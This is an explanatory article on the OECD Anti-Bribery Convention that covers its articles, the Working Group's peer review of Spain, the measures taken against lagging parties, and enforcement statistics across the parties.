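# The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: peer review, uneven enforcement by home states, and lessons for an AI treaty

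## What the Convention obliges states to do

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is a treaty that requires states to make it a crime to bribe foreign public officials in international business. States negotiated it in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly rich exporting economies. Ministers signed it on 17 December 1997, and it entered into force on 15 February 1999. By mid-2026 its 46 parties were the 38 OECD members and eight other states. The binding text is the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), which has 17 articles. The negotiating conference also adopted the OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997), which contains 37 numbered notes on interpreting the articles.

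A typical case involves at least a home state, where the company is incorporated or headquartered, and a host state, where the company does business and whose official takes the bribe. The Convention places its duties on the home state and covers only the supply of bribes, so it does not cover the official who takes the money.

### Why states wanted a treaty

The United States was the first country to outlaw bribing foreign officials, and it did so unilaterally. In the mid-1970s, Watergate prosecutors examining contributions to President Nixon's re-election campaign found secret corporate payments to officials at home and abroad. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, then offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed past bribes and introduced internal controls, and more than 400 came forward. Payments by the defence contractor Lockheed led to a scandal involving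 the prime minister of Japan. Congress responded by passing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in December 1977.

American companies soon complained that they were losing contracts because of the law. *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (Pieth, Low and Bonucci 2014), the standard legal commentary, describes how the US Department of Commerce turned these complaints into published estimates of lost business, often citing intelligence sources. For 1994 to 1998 the department counted 239 cases worth $108 billion. The companies had an incentive to report large losses, so the figures are better evidence of political pressure than of the amount of bribery. By the late 1980s there was pressure either to weaken or repeal the FCPA or to make competitors accept the same rule. In 1988 Congress loosened parts of the Act and instructed the president to seek an international agreement.

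Talks at the United Nations collapsed in 1979 over differences between North and South and between East and West. In 1989 the United States therefore took the matter to the OECD, whose members included the main exporters and were used to reviewing one another's policies. The members were reluctant. All of them prohibited the bribery of their own officials, but few felt responsible when their companies bribed foreign ones. Most still let companies deduct foreign bribes from taxable income. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, a deductible bribe of $1 million costs the company $600,000 and the home state's treasury $400,000.

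The Clinton administration pressed much harder from 1993. The OECD adopted a non-binding recommendation in 1994, and its members agreed in 1996 that foreign bribery should be a crime. France and Germany then insisted that a duty to change criminal law required a binding treaty. Negotiators finished the text in about six months.

Pieth and colleagues compare the negotiating position to a prisoner's dilemma. Exporting states would all be better off if none of their companies bribed, but a state that stopped alone would expect to lose contracts to the others. Article 15 reduced that risk by tying entry into force to export shares. The Convention would take effect only once five of the ten largest OECD exporters, together accounting for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports, had ratified it. After 1998, willing states could start without meeting this condition. By 14 December 1998,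 Japan, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom had ratified and accounted for 60.1 per cent, but a fifth ratification was still needed. Canada ratified on 17 December, and the Convention took effect sixty days later.

A party to the Convention must punish the bribery of any foreign official, including one whose country never joined. This differs from the usual reciprocal bargain, in which each state protects the others' officials. Pieth and colleagues call the arrangement "collective unilateralism", meaning that many states do together what the United States had done alone, each through its own prosecutors and courts. The reasoning is that companies are easier to deter than the officials who solicit bribes from them, and that bribery will stop if every serious bidder refuses to pay. The arrangement depends on even application, because a party that passes the law but does not enforce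 it gives its exporters an advantage that the others have forgone.

### The offence

Under Article 1, a person commits foreign bribery by intentionally offering, promising or giving a foreign public official an undue advantage, in money or otherwise. The briber must intend the official to act, or refrain from acting, in relation to official duties, so that the briber obtains or keeps business or gains some other improper advantage in international business. An offer is enough, even if the official refuses it. The offence also covers bribes given through an agent or to a third party whom the official has chosen. Parties must also punish complicity, which includes inciting or authorising a bribe.

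The OECD commentaries rule out several familiar defences. Bribery is an offence regardless of the size of the bribe, local custom or the tolerance of local authorities. It is still an offence if the company was the best-qualified bidder or claims it had no other way to win the contract.

The Convention's definition of "foreign public official" covers legislators, judges and administrators at every level of government, staff of international organisations, and people who perform a public function for a state-controlled enterprise. The last group is excluded if the enterprise competes on normal commercial terms, without subsidies or privileges. A purchasing manager at a subsidised state oil company would be covered.

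The offence has two express exceptions. A payment is lawful if the written law of the official's country, including its case law, permits or requires it. Small "facilitation" payments, made to get an official to perform a routine task such as issuing a permit, are also exempt. The negotiators accepted that such payments are corrosive and usually illegal where they occur, but thought prosecution from abroad was not a practical remedy.

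The Convention does not cover bribery between private firms, and many legal systems treat a payment to someone who has yet to take office as a separate matter. Its largest omission is that it does not require states to punish foreign officials who take bribes. Pieth and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a prosecuting state would have to decide who counts as an official in another country, and could hardly do so without regard to that country's own law. The Convention leaves punishing these officials to the host state, which may be unwilling or may be run by the people who took the money.

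### Companies, penalties and jurisdiction

Article 2 requires each party to establish the liability of "legal persons", meaning companies and other organisations with their own rights and duties, "in accordance with its legal principles". The qualification was necessary because in some legal traditions only a human being can commit a crime. Parties with such traditions may use administrative or civil liability instead. In general, the parties' measures may differ in form but must achieve comparable results, a standard known as "functional equivalence".

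Parties to the Convention differ in how they hold companies liable for foreign bribery. *The Liability of Legal Persons for Foreign Bribery* (Gordon and Hickman, 2016) mapped the law in the 41 countries that were parties in July 2016. Twenty-seven had criminal liability for companies and 11 had a non-criminal form. Argentina still had no corporate liability for foreign bribery. Sixteen parties appear to have had no experience of corporate liability before the Convention and built their systems without it, so the duty to hold companies liable changed national law a good deal.

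Article 3 requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". For individuals, they must be comparable to the penalties for bribing the state's own officials and must include enough prison time to make extradition possible. Parties must also be able to confiscate the bribe and its proceeds, or impose a financial penalty of similar effect. The Convention sets no minimum fine. Gordon and Hickman found that Hungary capped corporate fines at three times the benefit from the offence and Israel at four times, while the Czech Republic had a fixed ceiling equivalent to €54 million, whose deterrent effect depends on the size of the contract.

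Article 4 covers jurisdiction, a state's legal power to try a case. Every party must have jurisdiction over bribery committed "in whole or in part" on its territory, and the commentaries call for a broad reading that does not require an extensive physical connection. The duty is weaker for nationality jurisdiction, the power to prosecute a state's own nationals or companies for acts abroad. Only a party that already prosecutes its nationals for offences abroad must extend that power to foreign bribery, on the same conditions. One common condition is dual criminality, meaning that the act must be unlawful in both countries. If a party's jurisdiction rules prove ineffective against foreign bribery, it must take remedial steps.

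### Investigation, evidence and co-operation

Article 5 governs the decision to investigate or prosecute. National rules apply and prosecutors keep their discretion, but three things must not influence them: national economic interest, the possible effect on relations with another state, and the identity of the person or company involved. A government might want to spare a large exporter for any of these reasons. The commentaries add that discretion must rest on "professional motives".

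Article 5 is probably the Convention's most demanding article, and compliance with it is hard to check. It allows a prosecutor to drop a case for lack of evidence but not to protect a defence contract, and the two decisions may look alike from outside. The parties' sharpest dispute over its meaning followed Britain's decision in 2006 to end an investigation into the arms company BAE. The Convention does not require parties to bring any particular number of cases.

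The articles that follow deal with obstacles that can stop a willing prosecutor:

- **Time limits (Article 6).** Any limitation period, after which prosecution is no longer possible, must leave adequate time for investigation and prosecution. The article gives no number of years.
- **Money laundering (Article 7).** A party whose laundering law covers the bribery of its own officials must apply it on the same terms to foreign bribery, wherever the bribe took place.
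- **Accounting (Article 8).** Parties must prohibit and penalise off-the-books accounts, fictitious expenses and false documents that companies use to pay or hide bribes. These offences generally occur in the home state, and the commentaries note that they can fill gaps where the bribery itself happened elsewhere.
- **Legal assistance (Article 9).** Parties must give one another prompt help with evidence, and in criminal matters they may not refuse on the ground of bank secrecy. The duty runs only between parties, so a host state outside the Convention owes the investigators nothing under it.
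- **Extradition (Article 10).** Foreign bribery must be an extraditable offence. A party that refuses to hand over a suspect solely because he is its national must pass the case to its own prosecutors.

Article 12 requires the parties to take part in systematic monitoring through the OECD Working Group on Bribery, in which they review one another. The Convention creates no court and sets no penalty for a party that fails to comply. A party may withdraw on one year's notice.

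### A parent in A, a subsidiary in B, a bribe in C

An invented case shows how these duties fit together. A construction group has its parent company in state A and a subsidiary in state B, both parties to the Convention. The subsidiary wants a harbour contract in state C, which is not a party. The subsidiary's sales manager, a citizen of a fourth state, pays $2 million through a local agent to the head of C's port authority. The subsidiary wins the contract and sends its profit to the parent as a dividend.

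State C may prosecute everyone involved under its own law, and it is the natural place to try the port chief, but the Convention does not require it to prosecute. Joining the Convention would change little here, because the port chief is a domestic official in C's courts.

State B has the clearest duty. If the manager arranged the payment from an office in B, part of the offence took place there and B must have jurisdiction. If everything happened in C, B's jurisdiction depends on nationality. Gordon and Hickman found that at least 23 of the 41 parties could hold their own companies liable for bribery committed wholly abroad, while the position of another 16 was undetermined. In several of those states, the case against the company depended on jurisdiction over the individual who paid. The manager is not a citizen of B, so the subsidiary might escape liability along with him. The Working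 Group called a gap of this kind in Bulgarian law "a major shortcoming".

State A's obligations depend on what the parent did. If a director at headquarters approved the bribe, that is complicity committed at least partly in A, and A must be able to punish it. If the parent disguised the payment in its own books, A must also be able to penalise the false accounting. But no article makes a parent answerable for its subsidiary merely because it owns it, for example where headquarters set a sales target and asked no questions. National laws on this point varied in mid-2016.

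| What links the parent to the subsidiary's bribe | Parties (of 41) that could hold the parent liable |
|---|---|
| It took part in the bribery or directed it | at least 29 |
| It knew of the bribery or tolerated it | 7 |
| It approved the bribery afterwards | 3 |
| It had legal control of the subsidiary | 2 |
| It had control in practice | 3 |
| Some other basis, such as benefit to the parent | 10 |

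The low numbers partly reflect missing information. On every question except direct participation, the reviews Gordon and Hickman relied on left the position of 30 or more parties unsettled, often because no court had ruled. A company's lawyers would still conclude that a parent is safest when it does not know about a subsidiary's bribery.

In the United States, a parent company with enough control over a subsidiary may be liable for the subsidiary's bribery because the law treats the subsidiary as its agent. Under the United Kingdom's failure-to-prevent offence, a company is liable if someone acting for it bribes someone and the company lacked adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

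The parent may also not count as a national of any party, because parties define nationality differently. At least 16 parties treated a company as their own if it was formed under their law, and at least eight used its headquarters or seat of operations. A company formed in a state that applies the headquarters test, and run from a state that applies the incorporation test, could on paper be a national of neither. The Netherlands had a related problem because a Dutch court had declined to apply Dutch criminal law to "mailbox" companies, which are registered there but do all their business elsewhere.

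If a parent company's home state does not act, other states may. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act can apply to the parent if its shares trade in the United States, and British law can apply to a foreign company that carries on part of its business in the United Kingdom. When several parties to the Convention have jurisdiction, Article 4 requires them to consult if one of them requests it, but it does not give priority to the home state or any other party.

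### What the 2021 Recommendation adds

The parties have never amended the Convention, but they have updated its standards through the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Further Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (2009), which the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, revised in November 2021. The OECD defines a recommendation as a political commitment that is not legally binding, but every party must accept this one, and the Working Group reviews compliance with it. The rule against tax deductions for bribes also rests on recommendations. The Convention's articles do not mention these deductions, which made competitors' bribes cheaper in the 1980s.

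Under the 2021 text, parties should be able to proceed against a company even if they lack jurisdiction over the individual who paid the bribe, such as the foreign sales manager in the invented case. In deciding a company's nationality, they should consider both the law under which it was formed and the place from which its managers run it. A company should not escape liability by merging or restructuring, or by using a related company of any nationality to bribe "on its behalf". That phrase leaves a gap, because a parent that only collects the dividend can still argue that the subsidiary acted for itself.

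The revision also adds sections on bribe solicitation, confiscation, international co-operation and whistleblower protection. In proceedings over alleged retaliation, for instance, the employer should have to prove that it did not punish the employee for reporting. Companies may earn lighter penalties through good compliance programmes, but having one should not by itself clear them.

The 2021 text was also the first of these recommendations to include a section on non-trial resolutions, which are agreements that a company or individual negotiates with a prosecutor or other authority to end a case without a full court or administrative proceeding. In a deferred prosecution agreement, a common form, the prosecutor suspends charges while the company pays a penalty and reforms its controls, then drops the charges if the company keeps to the terms. Such agreements spare prosecutors a long trial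 over evidence scattered across several countries, but they can also hide a lenient deal. The OECD therefore recommends that parties publish the criteria for using them and, where appropriate, the main facts, the sanction and the reasons for it. A court or another competent authority should oversee the agreements, though that authority may be a law enforcement body. A settlement with a company should not protect the individuals involved or obstruct a prosecution in another country.

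## How the peer reviews work, followed through the review of Spain

The parties carry out the monitoring that Article 12 requires through peer review. Experts from two parties examine a third, and the whole Working Group then adopts a public report with recommendations. Spain is a useful example because it has gone through all four phases of review and has changed its law considerably. Yet by the end of 2022 it had sanctioned only two people, and no companies, for foreign bribery.

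### What each phase examines

The reviews first examined the wording of a country's laws and later focused more on how the country applied them (OECD, 2024). In Phase 1, the country answered a questionnaire about its legislation, and the Working Group compared the law with the Convention. Phase 2 added a visit of about a week, so that the reviewers could question the police, prosecutors, judges and tax officials who had to apply the new rules. In Phase 3, scheduled for 2009 to 2014, the visits were cut to about three days, and the reviewers concentrated on enforcement and on what the country had done about the weaknesses found in Phase 2.

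Phase 4 began in March 2016. Every review covers detection, enforcement and corporate liability. Reviewers tailor the rest to the country, starting with the Phase 3 recommendations it has not met. They generally leave out subjects that caused no trouble before, so a Phase 4 report is more a list of problems than a full description of a country's system.

Spain had its Phase 1 review in 2000 and its Phase 2 review in 2006. Two years later it had satisfactorily met only a few of the Phase 2 recommendations, according to the OECD's *Follow-Up Report on the Implementation of the Phase 2 Recommendations*. The Phase 3 review followed in December 2012. The headline of the OECD's announcement (2013) was about the absence of convictions, though the Working Group also welcomed a 2007 reform confirming that a specialised anti-corruption prosecution office had authority over serious foreign bribery.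 Spain received 35 recommendations. By the 2015 follow-up, it had fully implemented four and partly implemented ten, and had not implemented the other 21.

Those figures understate what Spain eventually did. It reformed its Penal Code in 2015, and over ten years of pressure its law became much better, though its practice changed very little. In its Phase 4 report, adopted in December 2022, the Working Group reassessed the 31 recommendations still open after the follow-up (OECD 2022). Spain had fully implemented 11, six of which concerned the definition of the offence and the penalties for it, and partly implemented 13. It had made no progress on the other seven, which included enforcing corporate liability, protecting whistleblowers and dealing with false accounting.

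### Questionnaires, examiners and the visit

The procedure for Phase 4 is in the Working Group's monitoring guide, which the OECD (2023) last revised in May 2023. Its template schedule runs for 39 weeks, not counting public holidays and weeks when the Working Group meets.

| Week | Step | Time until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretariat asks the other parties about the country | 6 weeks |
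| 6 | The Secretariat sends the country its questionnaires | 8 weeks, or 9 with translation |
| 14 | The country's answers fall due | 6 weeks |
| 20 | The reviewers visit the country | 6 weeks |
| 26 | The lead examiners receive a draft report | 2 weeks |
| 28 | The lead examiners' comments fall due | 2 weeks |
| 30 | The country receives the draft | 3 weeks, or 4 with translation |
| 33 | The country's comments fall due | 3 weeks |
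| 36 | All parties receive the draft | 3 weeks |
| 39 | The Working Group debates and adopts the report | |

The Secretariat, the OECD staff who support the Working Group, opens the review by asking the other parties what problems they see in the country and how well it has co-operated with their investigations. Their answers give the reviewers some evidence that does not come from the government under review. The country then receives a standard questionnaire, sent to every country under review, and a supplementary one about its own laws, cases and earlier weaknesses.

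Two parties serve as lead examiners. Where possible, one should have a legal system like that of the country under review, and one should have taken part in that country's Phase 3 review. Each normally appoints two experts and should try to include a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. Every party serves as lead examiner twice in a phase and pays its own experts' travel costs.

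Brazil and South Africa led the review of Spain. Brazil's team included the official in charge of leniency agreements at the comptroller general's office and a federal prosecutor, who missed the visit. South Africa sent a state advocate from its commercial crimes unit and a police brigadier who headed a section on government fraud. Three OECD legal analysts joined them. Most of these people handled corruption cases at home, which makes it harder for a government to satisfy them by describing its statutes.

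Visits normally last two to four days, but the one to Madrid ran for five, from 30 May to 3 June 2022. The reviewers met ministries, prosecutors, police, judges, companies, banks, lawyers, auditors, academics, journalists and non-governmental organisations. The host government must make available every official the reviewers ask to see, but need only make its best efforts to secure the attendance of people outside government. It may sit in on the sessions with companies and civil society but may not intervene, and in Madrid it did not attend them.

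The sessions let reviewers compare what a government has written with what its officials do. Spanish law requires courts to notify a procurement board when they ban someone from public contracts, so that the ban appears in an official register. Board officials told the reviewers that courts did not do so systematically, so the register that purchasing bodies checked before awarding contracts was incomplete.

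The evidence on development aid contained a plainer contradiction. Aid matters to the review because it pays for contracts in countries where companies may face demands for bribes. Spain's answers to the questionnaire covered only its development agency, AECID, which was the only aid body to attend the visit. AECID's representatives then said that it did not provide bilateral aid, which contradicted both the questionnaire answers and the OECD's own data. The reviewers concluded that they could not fully assess this part of the system, and they had no power to summon the other agencies or inspect their files.

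A country also does not have to disclose anything that its laws protect, such as the details of a live investigation. The reviewers can discuss cases with prosecutors in confidence, but they must leave confidential material out of the report. A published review therefore sometimes contains a conclusion about a country's cases without all the facts behind it.

### From draft to publication

The Secretariat writes the first draft, and the lead examiners add commentaries and proposed recommendations. The country can correct errors and record its disagreements, but it may not rewrite the report. If the lead examiners disagree with each other or with the Secretariat, the draft must note the dispute so that the full Working Group can settle it. Two other parties act as "facilitators" and discuss the draft in depth.

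The plenary considers the text in three readings. Delegates debate its substance in the first, and the country can bring its own experts to answer them. Between readings, the country, the lead examiners and the Secretariat meet separately to work through disputed passages. The second reading covers the recommendations, the executive summary and the press release, and the group also decides then whether the country needs any additional measures. The group adopts the report at the third reading.

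The parties adopt the report by "consensus minus one", meaning that every party except the country under review must agree. That country can insist that the report include its views, but it cannot block the findings. An ally could in principle hold out for softer wording, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happens because the debate is confidential.

The OECD publishes the report as soon as possible after the third reading. Within two months of the meeting, the country must publish at least the executive summary, the recommendations and the press release in a national language. About 27 calendar weeks passed between the visit to Spain and the adoption of the report on 8 December 2022, compared with 19 working weeks in the template.

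### What the Working Group found in Spain

Spain's economy was the 13th largest in the Working Group, and Spanish companies had invested about $565 billion abroad by 2021. Since the Phase 3 review, prosecutors had opened 46 foreign bribery investigations. By late 2022, they had closed 20 without an indictment, and one, which concerned publishing companies, had ended in sanctions against two individuals. The other 25 were still open, and only four of those had led to indictments. The Working Group called this level of enforcement "exceedingly low" for an economy of Spain's size whose companies operated in high-risk regions and industries.

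The report also explains why the investigations failed. Spanish prosecutors usually began by asking other states for evidence through mutual legal assistance. The Working Group praised their persistence: they used informal contacts to prepare their requests, chased late replies and sometimes travelled to the country concerned. But while they waited, the prosecutors made little use of searches, forensic accounting or digital analysis in Spain.

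If the other country did not help, the file often contained nothing else. Thirteen of the 20 closed cases ended because the foreign authorities had not replied or had said they were not investigating any Spanish person or company. Closing a case because the host state is not investigating makes the home state's action depend on the host state's, which comes close to defeating the purpose of the Convention.

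Spain's procedural rules made the waiting more damaging. Prosecutors had too little time for their preliminary inquiries, and a request for foreign evidence did not stop the limitation period, which for companies was only five years. The reviewers also worried about how much evidence was needed to open a judicial investigation. Prosecutors could need evidence before they could use searches and wiretaps to collect it, so the reviewers wanted these tools to be available from an early stage, if necessary by making a judge's authorisation easier to get.

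Many of the recommendations followed from this diagnosis. The Working Group asked Spain to give prosecutors more time, review the rules on suspending the limitation period and start domestic inquiries without waiting for replies from abroad. It also asked Spain to pass a whistleblower law urgently, clarify when a company is liable, provide guidance for companies that report themselves and consider introducing non-trial resolutions.

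The report includes a section on good practices, as Phase 4 requires, but the Working Group qualified it heavily. Because so few cases had concluded, the Group could not establish whether any of the practices had been effective.

### Two years later

Twelve months after a report, the Secretariat reminds the country to make progress. Within 24 months, the country must submit a written account of what it has done about each recommendation, or why it has done nothing. The account is due at least six weeks before the plenary that will consider it. The lead examiners and the Secretariat prepare an assessment, and the country has two weeks to comment. The Working Group then grades each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented. The OECD publishes the country's account with the group's conclusions as a cover note.

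In December 2023, a year before its full written report was due, Spain also had to give an oral update on the whistleblower bill and on enforcement, according to the OECD's press release on the review, *Spain needs to step up its foreign bribery enforcement without delay* (2022).

The Working Group graded Spain's progress in March 2025. The official minutes, the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025), give no totals and refer only to "varying levels of progress". *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025), a critical commentary on the follow-up report in the National Law Review, counts 15 of the 70 recommendations as fully implemented, 21 as partly implemented and 34 as not implemented. By that count, Spain had fully implemented 21 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 11 per cent at the same stage of Phase 3. The improvement may not mean much, since the two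 sets of recommendations differ in number and content.

One of the unmet recommendations concerned the *conformidad*, a plea bargain in which the defendant accepts the charge and a penalty before the court hears the evidence. The Working Group had asked Spain to publish the facts and penalties that defendants accept in these agreements. According to the National Law Review, Spain took no steps and cited its Criminal Procedure Code in response. Without publication, nobody outside the case can judge whether the penalty was severe enough to deter bribery.

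AECID, the development agency, had also been told to weigh the risk of corruption in a country before awarding aid contracts there, but still did not. The Working Group again asked for clearer rules on corporate liability and for enough time to complete judicial investigations. Both requests relate to the central weakness of 2022, because a prosecutor who waits years for foreign evidence needs the company to still be liable when it arrives.

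In other areas, Spain answered a specific request with a general measure. In response to a request for training on foreign bribery, it listed courses on economic crime and corruption without showing that they covered bribery abroad. When asked for enough staff to investigate foreign bribery, it cited 79 new posts in local prosecution offices, which are not directly responsible for these cases. The reviewers noticed both mismatches. This checking is probably the most valuable part of the follow-up, because Spain would have received credit for both measures if the reviewers had simply counted reforms.

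Spain adopted a law protecting whistleblowers in 2023. The Working Group had sought better protection since 2012 and had called the matter urgent in 2022, but a European Union directive also required Spain to legislate, so the reviews alone do not explain the law. Enforcement increased slightly, as Spain successfully concluded two more cases, bringing its total to three.

The group asked Spain to report again on selected recommendations in March 2027 and to report each year on enforcement. Its chair was also to write to the Spanish justice minister to express concern.

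### Measures for states that fall short

If a country fails to act on recommendations central to the Convention, the Working Group can require additional reports. If those do not help, it can order a repeat review, known as Phase 4bis, with a second visit focused on the most serious failings. The group used an earlier version of this procedure on the United Kingdom after the BAE decision.

The guide also lists eleven measures the group can take in response to continued failure. They run roughly from mild to severe, but the group may apply them in any order, combine them or invent others. The March 2025 minutes show how the group uses them.

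| Measure | Use in the March 2025 minutes |
|---|---|
| Expedited reports | Germany, on corporate liability reform |
| Monitoring sub-group of other parties | Hungary |
| Letter from the chair to ministers | Spain and Germany; the group also agreed to write to Norway's justice minister |
| Invitation to the country's ambassador | Denmark |
| Action plan with specific steps | Hungary, Poland and Mexico |
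| Technical mission | Slovenia, in a combined mission |
| High-level mission to meet ministers | Peru and Slovenia |
| Public statement of concern | None recorded |
| Due diligence warning | None recorded |
| Online list of high-priority recommendations | None recorded |
| Suspension of the next review phase | None recorded |

The nine countries in the table make up about a fifth of the parties, and several are wealthy states with strong legal systems. They were listed for different reasons. Denmark had submitted its one-year and two-year follow-up reports late. Its delegates apologised, but the Working Group still decided to invite the Danish ambassador to its June meeting. Poland had to return in June with specific actions and dates because the group judged its action plan insufficient. Hungary had already been through that stage, and the members of its monitoring sub-group viewed its revised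 plan favourably.

A mission to Slovenia in February 2025 held both technical and political talks, after which the group welcomed Slovenia's commitment to legislative reform. The high-level mission to Peru in January raised concerns about the independence of prosecutors and recent changes in the law. Peru promised to address them and had to report again in June. Mexico presented a plan on whistleblower protection and corporate liability, but as of March 2025 it had no foreign bribery investigations.

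These exchanges produced apologies, plans and promises, which are easier to obtain than prosecutions, but they show that governments take the process seriously enough to answer. Ministers rarely have a domestic reason to think about bribes that their companies pay abroad, and a delegation from Paris or a summons to the ambassador can bring the subject to their attention.

The due diligence warning would go further by announcing publicly that a country's poor implementation may justify closer checks on its companies. Banks, investors and business partners could then demand more documents or avoid some deals, and the affected exporters might press their own government to fix the problem. The measure would burden honest companies along with those that bribe. The Working Group must first warn the country confidentially in plenary, which lets the group threaten a public warning before issuing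 one.

Suspending a country's next review is an odder penalty, since a government might welcome the break. Under the guide, the country therefore stays under monitoring in its current phase, and the group can add further measures. The group must reconsider the suspension at least every two years.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the OECD Council suspended its participation in OECD bodies. The suspension was a response to the war, not to Russia's record on bribery, and it did not release Russia from its obligations under the Convention. The March 2025 minutes still include Russia among four countries whose oral updates the Working Group had postponed until June.

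### How much pressure the reviews exert

The OECD notes that Transparency International, an anti-corruption NGO, has called the monitoring system the "gold standard". The procedure fits that description, because a government cannot veto the findings or keep the report secret, and it has to let the reviewers talk to its critics. The Spanish report identifies specific weaknesses that a journalist, member of parliament or prosecutor could use, and the published follow-up shows which ones the government ignored.

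Peer review has much less force against a government that is willing to accept the embarrassment. The Working Group cannot fine a country, reopen a case that its prosecutors have closed or order them to charge a company. Publicity works only if people in the country under review care, and the victims of foreign bribery mostly live and vote elsewhere. A bad report may still worry a government that wants to be seen as a reliable member of the OECD, but how much governments care about this will vary a good deal.

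The reviews are also slow and far apart. The Working Group planned to finish Phase 4 in five to seven years, but its schedule runs from 2016 to 2026. Spain went ten years between its Phase 3 and Phase 4 reports, at least twice the limitation period for a company. Follow-up reports fill part of the gap, and countries can ask for a new assessment when their law changes. But after the 2015 follow-up, the Working Group did not fully grade Spain on its recommendations again for seven years.

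The reviewers also depend heavily on what governments tell them. The Working Group keeps a record of foreign bribery cases, known as the Matrix. At a meeting in March 2025, where fifteen countries gave oral updates, its chair urged more countries to supply updates and new cases in writing. The Secretariat does its own research and the other parties contribute their experience, so a government cannot easily hide a scandal that has reached the press or a foreign court, but it can much more easily hide that nobody is looking for new cases.

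These limits matter more now than in 2000. Outsiders can check a statute by reading it, but compliance with Article 5 is much harder to judge. Spain's reviewers judged the prosecutors' efforts with some precision, down to the reasons for closing 13 cases, but could not make the prosecutors investigate differently.

The reviews probably have most effect where a government already has some wish to act and needs a clear statement of what to change, a deadline, or an argument to use against domestic opponents. They have less effect on a government that prefers not to prosecute. A harder case came up at the same March 2025 meeting, when the United States reported on its pause in enforcing the FCPA and other parties voiced concern.

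### The design of Phase 5

The Working Group is preparing the next round of reviews. Its public survey on the future of its monitoring ran from 30 April to 25 May 2026 and received 99 responses. On 24 June, 48 representatives of companies, civil society, universities and professional bodies met the Group's 47 delegations at a consultation. The OECD says it aims for a phase that reflects "real-world challenges, emerging risks and practical experience", which leaves the main choices open.

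Under the current guide, the group should review its procedures and questionnaire 12 months before a new phase starts. If it does, Phase 5 is unlikely to begin before 2027. Spain's next written report is due in March 2027, so the group may have to decide how to treat the recommendations still open from 2022 while it is settling the new rules. Shorter gaps between gradings would address one weakness of the Spanish review, but the parties would have to pay for more examiners and staff.

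## How enforcement is distributed among the parties

Each party reports its concluded foreign bribery cases to the Working Group, which has published totals since its 2009 annual report. According to the OECD, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024, and imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative or civil proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind.

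By the end of 2009, 13 parties had sanctioned 148 individuals and 77 companies, according to *OECD reveals bribery data*, a notice of the first data release. The trade publication Compliance Week put the totals at 210 individuals and 90 companies by the end of 2011. The parties sanctioned an average of about 17 companies a year over the next ten years, and the same number from 2022 to 2024. The OECD takes the recent company cases as a sign that prosecutors are making wider use of non-trial resolutions, but on these figures the rate of company sanctions has held steady. Sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year afterwards.

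### Sanctions by country

A few countries account for most of these sanctions. The table gives the OECD's figures for criminal cases from February 1999 to the end of 2021, when the Convention had 44 parties. The last column is the number of companies sanctioned divided by the country's percentage share of world exports. Japan, for example, had 3.31 per cent of world exports and had sanctioned two companies, so its figure is 0.6.

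| Party | Share of world exports (%) | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned | Companies per percentage point of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.03 | 122 | 155 | 17.2 |
| France | 3.20 | 23 | 23 | 7.2 |
| Switzerland | 2.07 | 14 | 12 | 5.8 |
| United Kingdom | 3.13 | 25 | 16 | 5.1 |
| Italy | 2.49 | 19 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 7.25 | 354 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Japan | 3.31 | 13 | 2 | 0.6 |
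| Other 37 parties | 33.50 | 117 | 35 | 1.0 |
| All parties | 63.98 | 687 | 264 | 4.1 |

The United States had sanctioned 59 per cent of all sanctioned companies. Relative to its share of exports, it had sanctioned ten times as many companies as Germany and nearly nine times as many as the other 43 parties taken together. Germany had sanctioned 52 per cent of all sanctioned individuals, so the ranking depends on whether one counts companies or individuals. Per percentage point of exports, Germany had sanctioned 49 individuals and the United States 14.

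The adjustment for exports assumes that companies from different countries bribe about equally often for a given volume of trade, which cannot be exactly right. Companies from a country that sells weapons or oil-field services to badly governed states have more occasions to bribe than companies from one that sells car parts to its neighbours. A low figure could also mean that a country's companies are honest, since nobody knows how many bribes go undetected. But the difference in conduct would have to be enormous to explain a gap of nearly thirty to one between the United States and Japan. The calculation does not work for very small exporters. Latvia, with 0.09 per cent of world exports, would rank second, ahead of France, because it had sanctioned one company.

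The 17 parties that had imposed no sanctions by the end of 2021 were mostly small exporters. Together they accounted for 9.5 per cent of world exports, and Ireland, Mexico and Turkey made up more than half of that. A party without sanctions may still have prosecuted cases. Finnish courts had acquitted 18 individuals and four companies of foreign bribery and convicted none, although they had convicted three people of related offences. The low figures for Germany and Japan probably matter more to the Convention's aim of fair competition among exporters than the lack of sanctions in most of these 17 parties.

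### Problems with the counts

The US total includes many foreign companies. *Exporting Corruption 2022* (Dell and McDevitt 2022), the latest of Transparency International's reports on the Convention, states that four of the eight corporate FCPA settlements the Justice Department announced in 2020 were with foreign companies. If half of the 155 companies in the table were foreign, the US figure for its own companies would fall from 17.2 to about 8.6, still the highest of the seven countries. This matters because the Convention relies on home states to enforce it. A German company that settles only in Washington adds to the US total, although the case may show that Germany did not act.

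The German figure for individuals is inflated in a different way. It includes proceedings that prosecutors or courts closed after the accused met certain conditions, such as paying money to a charity. Some of these proceedings concerned related offences, which Germany could not separate from foreign bribery for part of the period. Germany has also changed its method, so its figures from before 2017 are not comparable with later ones. Since Germany accounts for half of all the individuals, comparisons of the overall totals over time are less reliable, including the one that suggests a slowdown after 2021.

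Each "case" in these figures is a person or company, not a bribery scheme, as the OECD's *Methodology Enforcement Data* (2017) explains. One scheme can add a parent company, its subsidiary and a manager to a single country's total. If several countries punish the same company, it appears in each country's total. The figures therefore show which authorities are active better than they show how many schemes those authorities have uncovered.

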